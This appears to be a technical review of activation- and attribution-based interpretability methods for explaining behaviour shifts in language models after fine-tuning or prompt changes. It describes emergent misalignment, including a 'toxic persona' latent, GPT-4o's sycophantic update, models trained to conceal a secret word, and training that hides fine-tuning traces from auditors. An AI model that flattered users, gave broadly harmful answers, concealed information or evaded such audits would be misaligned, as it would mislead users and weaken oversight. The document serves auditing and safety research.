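# Attribution-based and activation-based methods for explaining behaviour shifts in neural models

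## What a behaviour shift is and two ways to explain it

Developers keep changing language models by training them further, fine-tuning them on small specialised datasets, or rewriting the instructions that come before every conversation. Sometimes the model then behaves differently in a way nobody planned. Activation-based and attribution-based methods are used to explain such a shift in behaviour by looking inside the network. An activation-based method compares the numbers the network computes before and after the model is changed, and identifies those that differ. An attribution-based method estimates how much each internal quantity contributed to the new behaviour. Most of the work on both concerns large language models and dates from 2025 and 2026.

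One familiar behaviour shift occurred in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model that served ChatGPT. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, described the update as "overly flattering or agreeable". Its longer follow-up, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), added that the model also validated people's doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Within days, OpenAI softened the effect by editing the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede each conversation, and then restored the earlier model. OpenAI had no pre-release evaluation that tracked sycophancy. Its offline tests looked good, a small trial group seemed to like the update, and only a few expert testers had felt that something was slightly off.

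### Defining the shift

So a shift needs a measurement before anyone can explain it. Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change*, define one with four ingredients. A metric B turns a behaviour into a number, such as the share of requests that a model refuses. The reference model is the model before an intervention, and the updated model is the model after it. A threshold ε sets how large a change has to be before it counts. A behaviour shift has occurred when

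|B(updated model) − B(reference model)| > ε.

Their example is an imaginary medical assistant, where B is the percentage of urgent cases in which the model tells the user to seek immediate help. The original model does so 85% of the time. Fine-tuning on medical facts raises this to 90%, and a new prompt that asks for step-by-step reasoning then lowers it to 20%. With ε set to 10 percentage points, only the 70-point fall counts as a shift. The threshold depends on the metric and the stakes, and it also has to be large enough to exclude noise. If each model answered 100 separate prompts, a difference of 5 points at these rates would be about one standard error.

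The fall to 20% in this example involves no training. The network's weights (the numbers that training sets) stay the same and only the prompt changes, so "updated model" has to cover a network together with its prompt. In a real case, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, put eight pieces of harmful advice into the prompt of a Gemini model and then asked it 64 questions, many on unrelated subjects. They presented the same advice either as examples of how the assistant answers or as documents to consult. The examples produced a rate of broadly harmful answers 30.0 points higher for financial advice and 31.6 points higher for advice on extreme sports. With the documents, the rate stayed below 1%. Several other models showed no such gap, so not all models are this sensitive to framing.

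Much of the research on explaining behaviour shifts uses emergent misalignment as its test case. This is broadly harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow harmful task. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose solutions contained security holes. On selected questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, such as that AI should enslave humans, while the original model never did. The researchers found no similar misalignment when they trained on the same code but the user explicitly asked for it to be insecure, for example for teaching.

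That 20% depends on the metric as well as the model. The selected set had eight questions, and *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) notes that the rate was 6% over a larger set of 48. Usually a second language model judges each answer on a scale from 0 to 100, so the reported rate also depends on the judge and the cut-off. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) tighten the definition. They require that fine-tuning raise the rate of misaligned behaviour, that the change not be a mere loss of ability, and that both the prompt and the harmful content lie outside the training subject, so a model trained on bad medical advice that now gives more of it does not qualify.

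They then measured eight behaviours separately, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy, across eight models and thirteen fine-tuning datasets. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment could differ widely in which behaviours had become more common. An explanation of the overall rate may therefore combine changes that have different causes inside the network.

### Activations, latents and interventions

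A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and uses a stack of layers to compute a probability for every token that could come next. Activations are the numbers the network computes at a layer while processing an input, so they change with the input while the weights stay fixed. In a transformer, the standard design, each token has its own long list of numbers, and every layer takes that list as input and adds its output to it. This running total is called the residual stream. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the shared channel through which the parts of the network exchange information. Because the residual stream is a sum, it makes sense to ask what each part added to it.

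The individual numbers are often hard to interpret, because one unit can respond to several unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore look for directions, which are fixed patterns across the whole list whose strength in an activation tracks some property of the text. According to one influential hypothesis, networks represent many more of these directions than the list has entries, so some of them overlap.

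A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that learns such directions from examples. Its encoder converts an activation h into a long list of strengths z₁, z₂, and so on. Its decoder multiplies each strength by a learned direction dᵢ and adds the results up to rebuild the original:

h ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …

Training favours accurate reconstruction and pushes most of the strengths to zero, so each token involves only a few of a very large number of directions. Each learned direction is a latent, and its strength on a token is the latent's activation. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) typically uses 2 million latents.

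To interpret a latent, a person or a language model reads the passages that activate it most strongly and proposes a name. The property that the latent supposedly represents is called a feature. The distinction matters because, as Barez and colleagues caution, many SAE features may be illusory or may play no causal part in the output. Comparing two models also requires a shared set of latents. Researchers can run a single SAE on the activations of each model or train a crosscoder, which is a dictionary trained on both models together that gives every latent one direction per model.

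Several interventions test whether a direction affects a model's behaviour. Ablation removes a latent's contribution, or replaces it with its average over many texts, and records how the output changes. This roughly tests whether the behaviour requires the direction. Steering adds a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model generates text, which roughly tests whether the direction can produce the behaviour. Activation patching copies activations from one run into another, for instance from the reference model into the updated one, and checks whether the second run then shows the behaviour of the first.

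*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports two such tests on a small group of directions, associated with a persona, that existed in the model before fine-tuning. Removing them from the residual stream throughout fine-tuning cut the rate of broad misalignment from 27.7% to 0%. Adding them to the original model, with no fine-tuning, induced misalignment that increased with the amount added, up to 45.4%. These results are strong evidence that the directions influence the behaviour, but weaker evidence about how the fine-tuned model ordinarily produces it, because steering can affect several features at once or work through pathways that the model does not normally use, as Barez and colleagues point out.

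Interventions are also slow, because each latent needs its own run and there may be millions of latents. Gradients are faster to compute. A gradient is the amount an output score would change, per unit of change in an activation, if that activation changed very slightly. One forward pass and one backward pass give the gradients for all latents at a layer. Multiplying a latent's gradient by the difference between two of its activations estimates the effect of patching one for the other. This method is called attribution patching, and its accuracy depends on the gradient staying roughly constant between the two values.

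### Two questions

These tools can be used to find which features changed their activation between the reference model and the updated model, and which features contributed to the changed behaviour. These are different questions, but researchers have often used the answer to the first as a shortlist for the second. Dupre la Tour and Mossing describe earlier work of this kind at OpenAI. The researchers selected the latents whose activations changed most after a problematic fine-tuning, then steered with each one and had a language model grade the results. Steering with every latent would have taken too much compute, so they did not test latents outside the shortlist.

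The activation question has a weakness, because fine-tuning changes many things besides the behaviour of interest. A model that learns to give bad health advice may also pick up a tone, a typical answer length and a lot of medical vocabulary, and the latents for these can change a lot without making the answers harmful. Dupre la Tour and Mossing raise this objection to their own group's method, noting that the latents that changed most need not cause the behaviour. The activation question is still useful because it doesn't require deciding beforehand which behaviour to explain, so it can reveal changes that nobody thought to measure. Sycophancy in the GPT-4o update was a change of this kind.

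The word "attribution" needs some care, since three research communities use it for different things. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, sort the methods by what receives the credit for an output:

- Parts of the input, such as the tokens of a prompt. In the medical illustration, Ciaperoni and colleagues imagine that the updated model gives more weight to "mild" and less to "chest pain". Such a result shows which words matter but leaves open how the network uses them.
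- Training examples. The most direct method retrains the model without one example and looks at the difference, which is very expensive to repeat for a whole dataset.
- Internal components, from whole layers down to single neurons. SAE latents belong here.

Below, "attribution" without a qualifier means attribution to latents, or to internal units with human-readable names (concept attribution). Zhang and colleagues stress that the techniques overlap heavily, because all three communities rely on perturbations, gradients and linear approximations.

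Attribution also differs from causal effect. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) restricts the term "attribution" to splitting a single prediction into per-feature contributions. A causal effect is what would happen to the prediction if someone changed the feature from outside, and most attribution methods do not establish that without further assumptions. Inside a network, a researcher can at least test for a causal effect by ablating the latent and checking whether the prediction changes.

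### Three latents

An invented example shows how much the two answers can differ. Suppose fine-tuning has made a model flatter its users, and let the score be the log-probability the model assigns to one particular flattering reply. Each latent's contribution is its activation times its slope. If the score were exactly linear in the latent's activation, the contribution would equal the drop in the score from ablating the latent to zero. Each arrow in the table runs from the reference model to the updated model.

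| Latent | Activation | Slope | Contribution | Change in activation | Change in contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 → 6 | 0.02 → 0.02 | 0.02 → 0.12 | 5 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.5 → 1.0 | 3 → 3 | 1.5 → 3 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| C | 2 → 2 | 1 → 3 | 2 → 6 | 0 | 4 |

Ranking the latents by change in activation gives the order A, B, C, and ranking them by change in contribution reverses it. Latent A's activation changed ten times as much as B's, yet A accounts for under 2% of the total change in contribution (0.1 out of 5.6) because the later layers barely use it for this reply. It might track a formatting habit that happened to be in the fine-tuning data. Latent C accounts for 71% of the total, but a comparison of activations would miss it because its activation is the same in both models and only the effect of that activation on the reply differs.

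The arithmetic behind this is general. A contribution is a product, so it can change because either factor changes:

change in contribution = (average slope × change in activation) + (average activation × change in slope),

where each average is over the two models. The opening term covers a change in how active the latent is, and the closing term a change in how the network uses it. For A and B the slope is constant and everything falls under activation (0.02 × 5 = 0.1 and 3 × 0.5 = 1.5). For C everything falls under use (2 × 2 = 4).

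When both factors change, the total is still exact, but the split between them depends on a convention. If a latent's activation goes from 1 to 3 and its slope from 1 to 2, its contribution rises from 1 to 6. The formula assigns 3 units of the 5-unit increase to activation and 2 to use. Holding the slope at its reference value would instead assign 2 units to activation, and holding it at its updated value would assign 4. Whether a shift is "mostly" due to new activations or to new uses of old ones therefore depends partly on this choice.

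Fine-tuning can change a latent's slope by altering the weights of later layers, so that they respond differently to a direction that already existed. In a nonlinear network, a new prompt can also change the slope without changing the weights, because it changes the other activations that those layers combine with the latent. Activation differences give the same ranking as contribution differences when slopes are stable and roughly equal across latents, but neither condition is safe to assume.

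The example compares two models on one reply, but the term "attribution difference" also covers other comparisons. Dupre la Tour and Mossing use a single model and compare two completions of the same prompt, one that shows the unwanted behaviour and one that does not. They compute attributions over the prompt tokens, where the activations are identical for both completions because the model processes the prompt before it generates either. The difference in scores therefore comes entirely from the slopes, as it does for latent C.

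## Finding which internal activations changed

The most direct way to see how fine-tuning changed a network internally is to run the reference and updated models on the same text and subtract one set of activations from the other. A reader can't interpret the resulting numbers directly, so the methods differ mainly in how they make them interpretable. Some convert both sets of activations into SAE latents and rank the latents by how much they changed. Others describe the raw difference in words.

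### Ranking latents by their change

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, describe a latent-based procedure that later studies have copied. This is the OpenAI method whose shortlist Dupre la Tour and Mossing later criticised. It requires an updated model that shows some unwanted behaviour, a set of prompts that bring the behaviour out, and a grader that scores it. The steps are:

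1. Run both models on the prompts and record the activations at one layer, usually near the middle of the network.
2. Encode both sets of activations with the same SAE, so that each latent has the same direction in both models.
3. Average each latent's activation over all tokens and prompts, separately for each model.
4. Subtract the reference model's average from the updated model's average. This is the latent's activation difference, Δ.
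5. Sort the latents by Δ and keep those at the top.
6. Steer with each candidate. Adding its direction to the reference model should produce the behaviour, and subtracting it from the updated model should suppress it.
7. Read the passages that most activate the surviving latents, and name them.

Everything up to step 5 is a measurement of activations, and the evidence about causes comes from step 6.

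The averaging in step 3 affects which latents rank highest. Suppose one latent jumps from 0 to 5 on one token in a hundred, while another rises from 0.2 to 0.4 on every token. Their averages rise by 0.05 and 0.2, so the second latent ranks higher, even though the first may jump on the word that makes an answer harmful. Many of the latents that Wang and colleagues identified track properties of long passages, such as sarcasm, and averaging favours such latents.

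Using one SAE for both models also assumes that each direction still represents the same thing after fine-tuning. An SAE cannot show a change along a direction it never learned, which is one reason some researchers train crosscoders on both models instead.

### The toxic persona latent in GPT-4o

Wang and colleagues applied the procedure to emergent misalignment in GPT-4o. They trained an SAE with 2.1 million latents on activations from the base model (before chat training), because they suspected that the representations behind the surprising generalisation form during pre-training. For each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, they generated 6,000 questions with correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on the wrong answers in any subject made it broadly misaligned, while fine-tuning on the correct ones did not.

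To rank the latents, the researchers used 44 prompts, such as a question about what the model would do as ruler of the world. They averaged the activation differences over nine misaligned models, eight trained on obviously wrong advice and one on insecure code, and numbered each latent by its rank. They then steered GPT-4o with each of the top 1,000 latents at one fixed strength and kept the 40 that produced the most misalignment. For each of these, they tried a range of strengths and chose the highest at which no more than 10% of answers were incoherent, and they ended with ten latents.

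Latent #10 was the most effective. In pre-training text, it is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. In chat data, it activates on jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training), especially those that tell the model to play a character without rules. Steering GPT-4o with it produced answers in the style of a comically evil villain, so the researchers named it the "toxic persona" latent. Six of the other nine relate to sarcasm, including one active on long passages of sarcastic bad advice.

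Ranked by increase in activation, these ten latents were 10th, 31st, 55th, 89th, 249th, 269th, 274th, 340th, 401st and 573rd. The nine latents whose activation rose most all had effects too weak to be selected, and a shortlist of 100 would have included only four of the final ten. The ranking made the search feasible, but it was a poor guide to which latents mattered, and nobody knows how many relevant ones it excluded.

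To investigate why training on bad car advice strengthens the villain latent (#10), Wang and colleagues steered GPT-4o with this latent instead of fine-tuning it, and measured how well it then predicted the answers in each fine-tuning dataset. Its predictions improved on all the incorrect-advice datasets and worsened on almost all the correct ones. Strengthening the latent is therefore an easy way to fit bad advice. They propose that a model learns many characters during pre-training, and that fine-tuning amplifies the ones who would plausibly give the answers in the data. In their account, the misbehaviour spreads because characters who would give bad advice also behave badly in other ways.

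The explanation covers only part of the behaviour, though. Steering with latent #10 made the model recommend more illegal acts but did not make it less accurate. Steering with latent #31, which is linked to sarcasm, did cause factual errors. No single latent reproduced the mixture of misbehaviours in any of the fine-tuned models.

Latent #10 was also a good warning sign. Its activation difference separated every misaligned model in the collection from every aligned one, although the collection included the models used to select the latent. When the researchers mixed correct and incorrect data, its activation rose clearly at only 5% incorrect data, while the models still scored 0% on the misalignment test. Misaligned answers appeared at 25% incorrect data for health advice and 75% for code.

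However, the latent's activation did not always change with the behaviour. Fine-tuning a misaligned model on a small amount of correct health advice reduced its misalignment score to 0.5%, but the latent's activation did not return to its original level. Some models fine-tuned on human-written data gave misaligned answers with little activation of the latent. Many of those answers were nearly incoherent, and the researchers believe they have a different cause.

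An auditor who does not know what has gone wrong has no prompts that bring out the behaviour. To simulate this, Wang and colleagues repeated the ranking on 100 random examples from each fine-tuning dataset. The toxic persona latent and the three main sarcasm latents ranked between 45th and 73rd, so an auditor reading the top 100 would have found them. Two of the original ten fell outside the top 1,000. The steering step still requires a behaviour to grade, and the researchers do not know how well it would work without one. They also describe their case as fairly easy, because they already knew about the misbehaviour, a language model could detect it reliably, and the fine-tuning was so short and narrow that a misaligned representation was likely to be among the largest changes.

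### Replication in open-weight models

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the analysis on four models with public weights (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B). They compared each misaligned model, which had been fine-tuned on bad answers in medicine, law or security, with a model fine-tuned on good answers in the same subject, rather than with the original model. Both models had learned the subject, so changes due to it should largely cancel. The models trained on bad answers gave misaligned responses to eight open-ended questions 17% to 35% of the time, compared with less than 1% for those trained on good answers.

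Only 7% to 27% of the SAE latents shifted, depending on the model and layer, and a small fraction of those accounted for most of the total change. The researchers then used the latents' labels to classify the 200 that increased most and the 200 that decreased most. Most of these had no obvious connection to alignment and tracked things like conversation structure, prompt format or a particular token, even though the comparison was designed to remove irrelevant changes. Among the rest, the same themes recurred in all four models. Latents for jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and roleplay increased, while latents for refusals, crisis response, empathetic language and the model's identity as an assistant decreased.

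The researchers picked 126 latents by hand from these lists, about 30 per model, and steered with them. Steering with 25 of the latents (20%) induced misalignment while keeping the answers coherent. The strongest was a Gemma 3 latent that responds to requests for an "evil" or uncensored assistant. Steering with it produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with 35% for the most misaligned fine-tuned version of the same model. Like other steering results, this doesn't establish how much the fine-tuned model relies on the direction. Subtracting directions also reduced misalignment in some cases, and one Gemma 2 latent brought the fine-tuned models' misalignment rate down to about 1%. But the latents that were best at causing misalignment were not reliably the best at removing it.

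A latent's rank by activation difference did not correlate with its steering effect in any of the models. Vetter and colleagues also steered three of the models with 50 latents drawn at random from the same lists of large shifts. At the best coherent strength, the average misalignment rate was between 0.06% and 0.20%, compared with 2.2% to 4.6% for the hand-picked latents. Among the listed latents, then, the labels were a much better guide to steering effect than the size of the shift. But selecting by label was subjective and would have missed any latent whose label did not sound like misalignment. An earlier replication that selected latents differently had already found three of the four effective Llama latents and one of Qwen's, which is somewhat reassuring.

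In the same study, the researchers investigated what kind of text these latents come from. The four models' training data is not public, so they used one million web documents as a substitute and ranked them by how strongly they activated each of 23 effective latents. The top documents were often about villains, domination and coercion, and many were blogs, opinion pieces or fan pages about fictional characters. The sarcasm latents were active on documents that covered a wide range of topics and shared only a mocking tone.

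Fine-tuning a model on the 1,000 top documents for a latent increased that latent in 21 of 23 cases, and in eight of them the increase was among the 200 largest. But training on human-written documents did not make the models coherently misaligned. Vetter and colleagues tested three of the latents with documents that a language model had reformatted as questions and answers. The highest misalignment rate was 4.6%, in a model that was incoherent about a third of the time. When the language model wrote new questions and answers on the same themes, the rate in Gemma 3 reached 10.4%, against 4.0% for material based on random documents. Increasing a persona latent is therefore not enough to produce coherent misalignment, at least by the amounts these documents caused. The form of the training data also matters, although the experiments cannot separate the effect of the question-and-answer format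 from that of the style of machine-written text.

### Screening the candidates with causal tests

If most large shifts are irrelevant, a developer who wants to act on the results needs a stricter filter. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) built one in *BLOCK-EM* to prevent emergent misalignment during training. They used an SAE with about 131,000 latents to compare Llama 3.1 8B with a version fine-tuned on bad financial advice, and selected the 250 latents whose activations increased most and the 250 whose activations decreased most on the same 44 prompts.

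The researchers then ran two tests on each candidate latent. In the induction test, they steered the original model in the direction that fine-tuning had moved the latent and measured how much misalignment rose. In the repair test, they steered the misaligned model in the opposite direction and measured how much misalignment fell. They scored each latent by the sum of the two effects and kept about 80. For each of these, they searched for the strongest steering that left no more than 10% of answers incoherent, then scored the latents again and kept 20.

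They then fine-tuned the original model from scratch with an additional penalty on those 20 latents. If z is a latent's activation in the model being trained and z₀ is its activation in a frozen copy of the original, the penalty on each token is

Σ max(0, z − z₀)² over latents that had increased + Σ max(0, z₀ − z)² over latents that had decreased.

The penalty is zero unless a latent moves in the direction associated with misalignment. A multiplier λ sets the penalty's weight relative to the ordinary training loss. On 29 prompts not used in the selection, ordinary fine-tuning on bad financial advice gave a misalignment rate of 40%. A moderate λ reduced the rate to 21% with almost no loss of coherence, while a very high λ reduced it to 2.8% but made 12% of the answers incoherent. The latents from the finance comparison also worked when the researchers fine-tuned on other subjects. Averaged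 over six subjects at a single setting, misalignment fell by 93% and incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points. The models still learned to give bad advice in the subject they were trained on nearly as well as they did without the penalty.

To check whether the causal tests helped, Ustaomeroglu and Qu repeated the training while blocking either 20 random latents or the 20 with the largest activation differences. Blocking random latents did not reduce misalignment. Blocking those with the largest differences reduced it partly, but much less than blocking the latents that had passed the tests. This comparison is more practical than a correlation between rank and steering effect, because it measures what happens to the model when a developer relies on the ranking.

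| Study | Models compared | Candidates chosen by shift | How the researchers narrowed them | Latents left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-4o before and after bad fine-tuning | 1,000 increases | Steering, in two rounds | 10 |
| Vetter and colleagues | Bad and good fine-tunes of four open models | 200 increases and 200 decreases per subject | Reading labels, then steering | 4 to 9 per model |
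| Ustaomeroglu and Qu | Llama 3.1 8B before and after bad fine-tuning | 250 increases and 250 decreases | Induction and repair tests, in two rounds | 20 |

Misalignment could also arise without the 20 latents. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained for more epochs (passes through the data), misaligned answers gradually returned, even with a strong penalty. Freezing all the layers after the blocked one did not prevent this. Copying the original model's activations into the longer-trained model at the blocked layer removed the misalignment, so the cause was already present at that layer, outside the 20 latents. A new search on the longer-trained model found further latents that could steer the behaviour, and blocking both sets kept the rate of misaligned answers lower. A list of latents obtained from one pair of models describes how misalignment arose in that training run, but further training can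 produce misalignment through other latents.

### Reading the difference without an SAE

Training an SAE is a substantial project, and many models do not have one. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, showed that the raw difference can be informative without any dictionary of latents. Their method, the Activation Difference Lens (ADL), also dispenses with prompts that bring out the behaviour. It runs both models on 10,000 samples of ordinary text that have no connection with the fine-tuning, and looks only at the first five tokens of each. For position j, the difference at the middle layer is

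δⱼ = average of (updated model's activation − reference model's activation),

where the average is over all the samples. Since the text is unrelated to the fine-tuning, whatever remains in the average is something that the updated model adds regardless of what it is reading.

The method interprets δ in three ways. The logit lens applies the network's final step to δ, as if it were the last layer's activation, and lists the highest-scoring tokens. Patchscope, which gave better results, uses a prompt that repeats words in pairs, such as "cat → cat". It replaces the activation of the prompt's last token with a scaled copy of δ, and the model's prediction of the next token serves as a translation of δ. Steering adds δ to the updated model's activations while it answers everyday requests, at the highest strength that keeps the text coherent.

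The researchers tried this on 33 models that they or others had fine-tuned to have a known peculiarity. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, six were emergently misaligned, six had been trained to play a game in which they had to hide a secret word, and one had been trained to prefer cats. Between 20% and 80% of the top 20 Patchscope tokens were relevant to the fine-tuning, depending on the type of model. For a model trained on false facts about baking, the most likely token was "Culinary". For the model trained to prefer cats, "cat", "tiger" and "kitty" were near the top, although its training data contained only number sequences. When the researchers steered a model trained on risky financial advice and asked it for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it recommended high-growth stocks.

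People who already know what a model was fine-tuned for can easily see a pattern in a list of tokens. Minder and colleagues therefore gave the results to an agent, a version of GPT-5 that could also prompt both models, and asked it to work out the purpose of the fine-tuning. Another language model graded its description from 1 to 5. A black-box agent received ordinary answers to the same requests and could also send prompts, but had no information about activations.

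| Agent | Prompts it could send | Grade 2 or higher | Grade 4 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| With ADL results | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| With ADL results | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Black-box | 50 | 39% | 1% |

A grade of 2 required only identifying the subject of the training data or the fact that the advice was bad for the misaligned models, and naming the topic for false facts. The 30% that reached grade 4 included specific details, which the black-box agent almost never found. The advantage was not uniform, since the black-box agent did very well on the secret-word models, which openly talk about the game they are playing. A repeat with another agent and other graders gave similar results, so the findings did not depend much on the choice of language model.

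Unlike the SAE ranking, ADL produces one direction per position that summarises the whole change. An auditor can use these directions to learn what the fine-tuning was about, but not to separate the change into parts or identify which part is responsible for a particular behaviour.

### Turning differences into sentences

A list of tokens still leaves the reader with a lot to interpret. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina et al., 2026) tries to produce descriptions in plain English. A natural language autoencoder consists of two language models. One receives an activation and writes a short text about it, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from the text alone. Training rewards both models for accurate reconstruction, so the text has to carry information about the activation, and training doesn't require correct descriptions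 to learn from.

These systems learn from single activations of one model, not from differences between two models, so the researchers first checked whether arithmetic on activations carries over to the descriptions. They combined the activations of the three given words in analogies such as "king − man + woman ≈ queen" and had the autoencoder describe the result. At the most informative position, the descriptions contained the missing fourth word in 80% to 87% of cases across four models and almost never mentioned the subtracted word. The researchers also checked whether an autoencoder trained on the original model still works on fine-tuned versions. It worked on most lightly fine-tuned models, though it was clearly less accurate on the largest, Llama 3.3 70B, and it failed on a version of Qwen that had been further trained extensively on code.

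They then used prompts unrelated to the game to describe the differences between the original models and versions that conceal a secret word. For most of the concealing models, the word appeared in at least some of the descriptions. The most informative tokens came before the user's message, in the fixed text that opens every conversation, so the method could reveal the secret before the model had generated anything. Some of the successes were luck, because "book" appeared often in the autoencoders' descriptions for every model, including those hiding a different word.

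For emergent misalignment, the sentences from natural language autoencoders were less useful than the tokens from ADL. Blasi Núñez and colleagues ran the agent test on three misaligned versions of Qwen 2.5 7B, trained on risky financial advice, bad medical advice and extreme sports. The agent's average grade was 3.55 with ADL, 3.18 with activation oracles (language models trained on labelled examples to answer questions about activations) and 2.67 with natural language autoencoders. The black-box agent scored 1.80 with five prompts. With only three models, the order of the methods is uncertain, and on the medical model the autoencoder nearly matched ADL and beat the oracle.

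Blasi Núñez and colleagues traced the weakness to the style of the descriptions, which typically open with a label for genre and format, such as "Blog-style article tone with actionable financial advice structure". The agent mistook these recurring labels for the main finding and overlooked the misconduct. Further training on differences raised the rate at which descriptions of held-out Qwen models included the secret word from 9% to 36%, but for Gemma 3 12B the rate rose only from 6% to 10%.

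### Whether the traces come from overfitting

A model trained on cake recipes carries a trace of baking even when it reads the first few words of an unrelated web page. Minder and colleagues suspect that overfitting is the cause. Every document in a narrow dataset is about the same topic, so the model can improve its predictions by representing that topic all the time, and nothing in the data penalises it for doing so on unrelated text. If they are right, the traces are partly an artefact of how researchers build their test models, and ADL's success rate would not carry over to ordinarily trained models.

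They tested the idea by removing the trace. As the updated model processed a text, they replaced the part of its activation along δ with the reference model's. This made predictions on the fine-tuning documents worse in all three models. On ordinary text, it improved predictions in Llama and Qwen, as one would expect if the trace were a harmful bias. In Gemma, predictions on ordinary text got slightly worse, but replacing unrelated directions had about the same effect, so that result is uninformative.

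The data-mixing experiment is stronger evidence. Minder and colleagues trained models on 40,000 documents containing false facts, mixed with increasing amounts of ordinary web text. Adding one ordinary document for every ten fine-tuning documents weakened the traces substantially. With equal amounts, no agent averaged above grade 2. With twice as much ordinary text, answers steered with δ were hardly closer to the fine-tuning data than unsteered answers.

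In Llama, the added text also made the model learn the false facts less well, which may be partly why the trace faded. This effect was much smaller in Qwen and Gemma, which still held most of the false beliefs after the trace had faded. A weak trace is therefore poor evidence that fine-tuning changed little.

The researchers also found little or no readable trace when they applied ADL to ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects and aims. Models adapted to a whole professional domain fell between this case and narrow fine-tuning. Updates to a commercial chat model are usually closer to ordinary chat training, so the 91% success rate applies only to narrow fine-tuning on uniform data. Wang and colleagues note a similar limit to their own ranking. A developer can also remove the trace deliberately. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026)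 found that ADL can miss a hidden behaviour when training penalises the model for departing from the reference model on ordinary text.

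## Feature sets trained on both models together

If fine-tuning adds a direction that the reference model never used, an SAE trained on the reference model has no latent for it. Part of the addition then appears as small increases in latents that point roughly the same way, and the rest goes into the reconstruction error, which a ranking of latents leaves out. An SAE trained on the updated model would probably have a latent for the new direction, but nothing would mark that latent as new.

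Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues offer a partial remedy in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*. They start from the reference model's SAE and fine-tune the dictionary itself, so that its directions can follow the change. In *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) at the AI company Anthropic train one dictionary, which they call a crosscoder, on both models from the start.

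### One strength, two directions

A crosscoder takes two activations for each token, h from the reference model and h′ from the updated model, usually at the same layer. From both together it computes a single strength for each latent:

zⱼ = max(0, eⱼ·h + e′ⱼ·h′ + bⱼ),

where eⱼ and e′ⱼ are learned encoder directions and bⱼ is a constant. Each latent also has two decoder directions, one per model. Leaving out constants, the reconstructions are

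ĥ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … and ĥ′ = z₁d′₁ + z₂d′₂ + …

Training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + ‖h′ − ĥ′‖² + μ Σ zⱼ(‖dⱼ‖ + ‖d′ⱼ‖),

where ‖·‖ is the length of a vector and μ sets the weight of the last term, known as an L1 penalty. If a latent helps to reconstruct only one model, the penalty shrinks its direction in the other model to zero. Adding the two lengths is important here. If the penalty used the length of the two directions joined into one long vector, its pressure on a short direction would fade as that direction approached zero. With a sum, the pressure stays constant all the way down.

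Researchers can therefore look for new latents by comparing lengths. The relative norm of a latent is

½ × (1 + (‖d′‖ − ‖d‖) / max(‖d′‖, ‖d‖)).

The score comparing the lengths of a latent's directions in the two models is 1 if the latent has a direction only in the updated model, 0 if it has one only in the reference model, and 0.5 if the two are equally long. A common cut-off for calling a latent "new" is 0.9, which allows the reference direction to be up to a fifth as long as the updated one.

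Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with 1 million latents on the middle layers of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The relative norms fell into three clear groups, with between 4,000 and 5,000 latents specific to each model and nearly all the rest shared. For most shared latents, their directions in the two models were closely aligned. For a few thousand, the directions barely matched or were even opposed, and the researchers suspect that the fine-tuned model uses an old concept in a new way here.

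A few of the model-specific latents had clear meanings, but most were not easy to interpret. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found that model-specific latents tend to be active on more tokens than other latents and to respond to several unrelated things.

### Old concepts that look new

Part of the explanation is that both models shared many of these latents. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) showed two ways the L1 penalty can make a shared concept look new.

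Complete shrinkage affects concepts that are present in both models but weaker in the reference model. Suppose a concept has strength 1 in the updated model and 0.3 in the reference model, and the penalty is 0.6 per unit of length. With z fixed at 1, the best length n for the reference direction minimises (0.3 − n)² + 0.6n, which gives 0. The best length for the updated direction minimises (1 − n)² + 0.6n, which gives 0.7. The true strengths correspond to a relative norm of 0.85, below the cut-off for a new latent, but the learned lengths give exactly 1, so the concept wrongly counts as new.

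In latent decoupling, the crosscoder splits one shared concept between two latents, one with a direction only in the reference model and one with a direction only in the updated model. A single shared latent of strength z adds a sparsity penalty of μz(‖d‖ + ‖d′‖), and the two separate latents add μz‖d‖ + μz‖d′‖. Both the penalties and the reconstructions are equal, so the loss is no lower for the shared version. In a crosscoder trained on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, Minder and colleagues found 109 such pairs whose directions were nearly identical (cosine similarity above 0.9).

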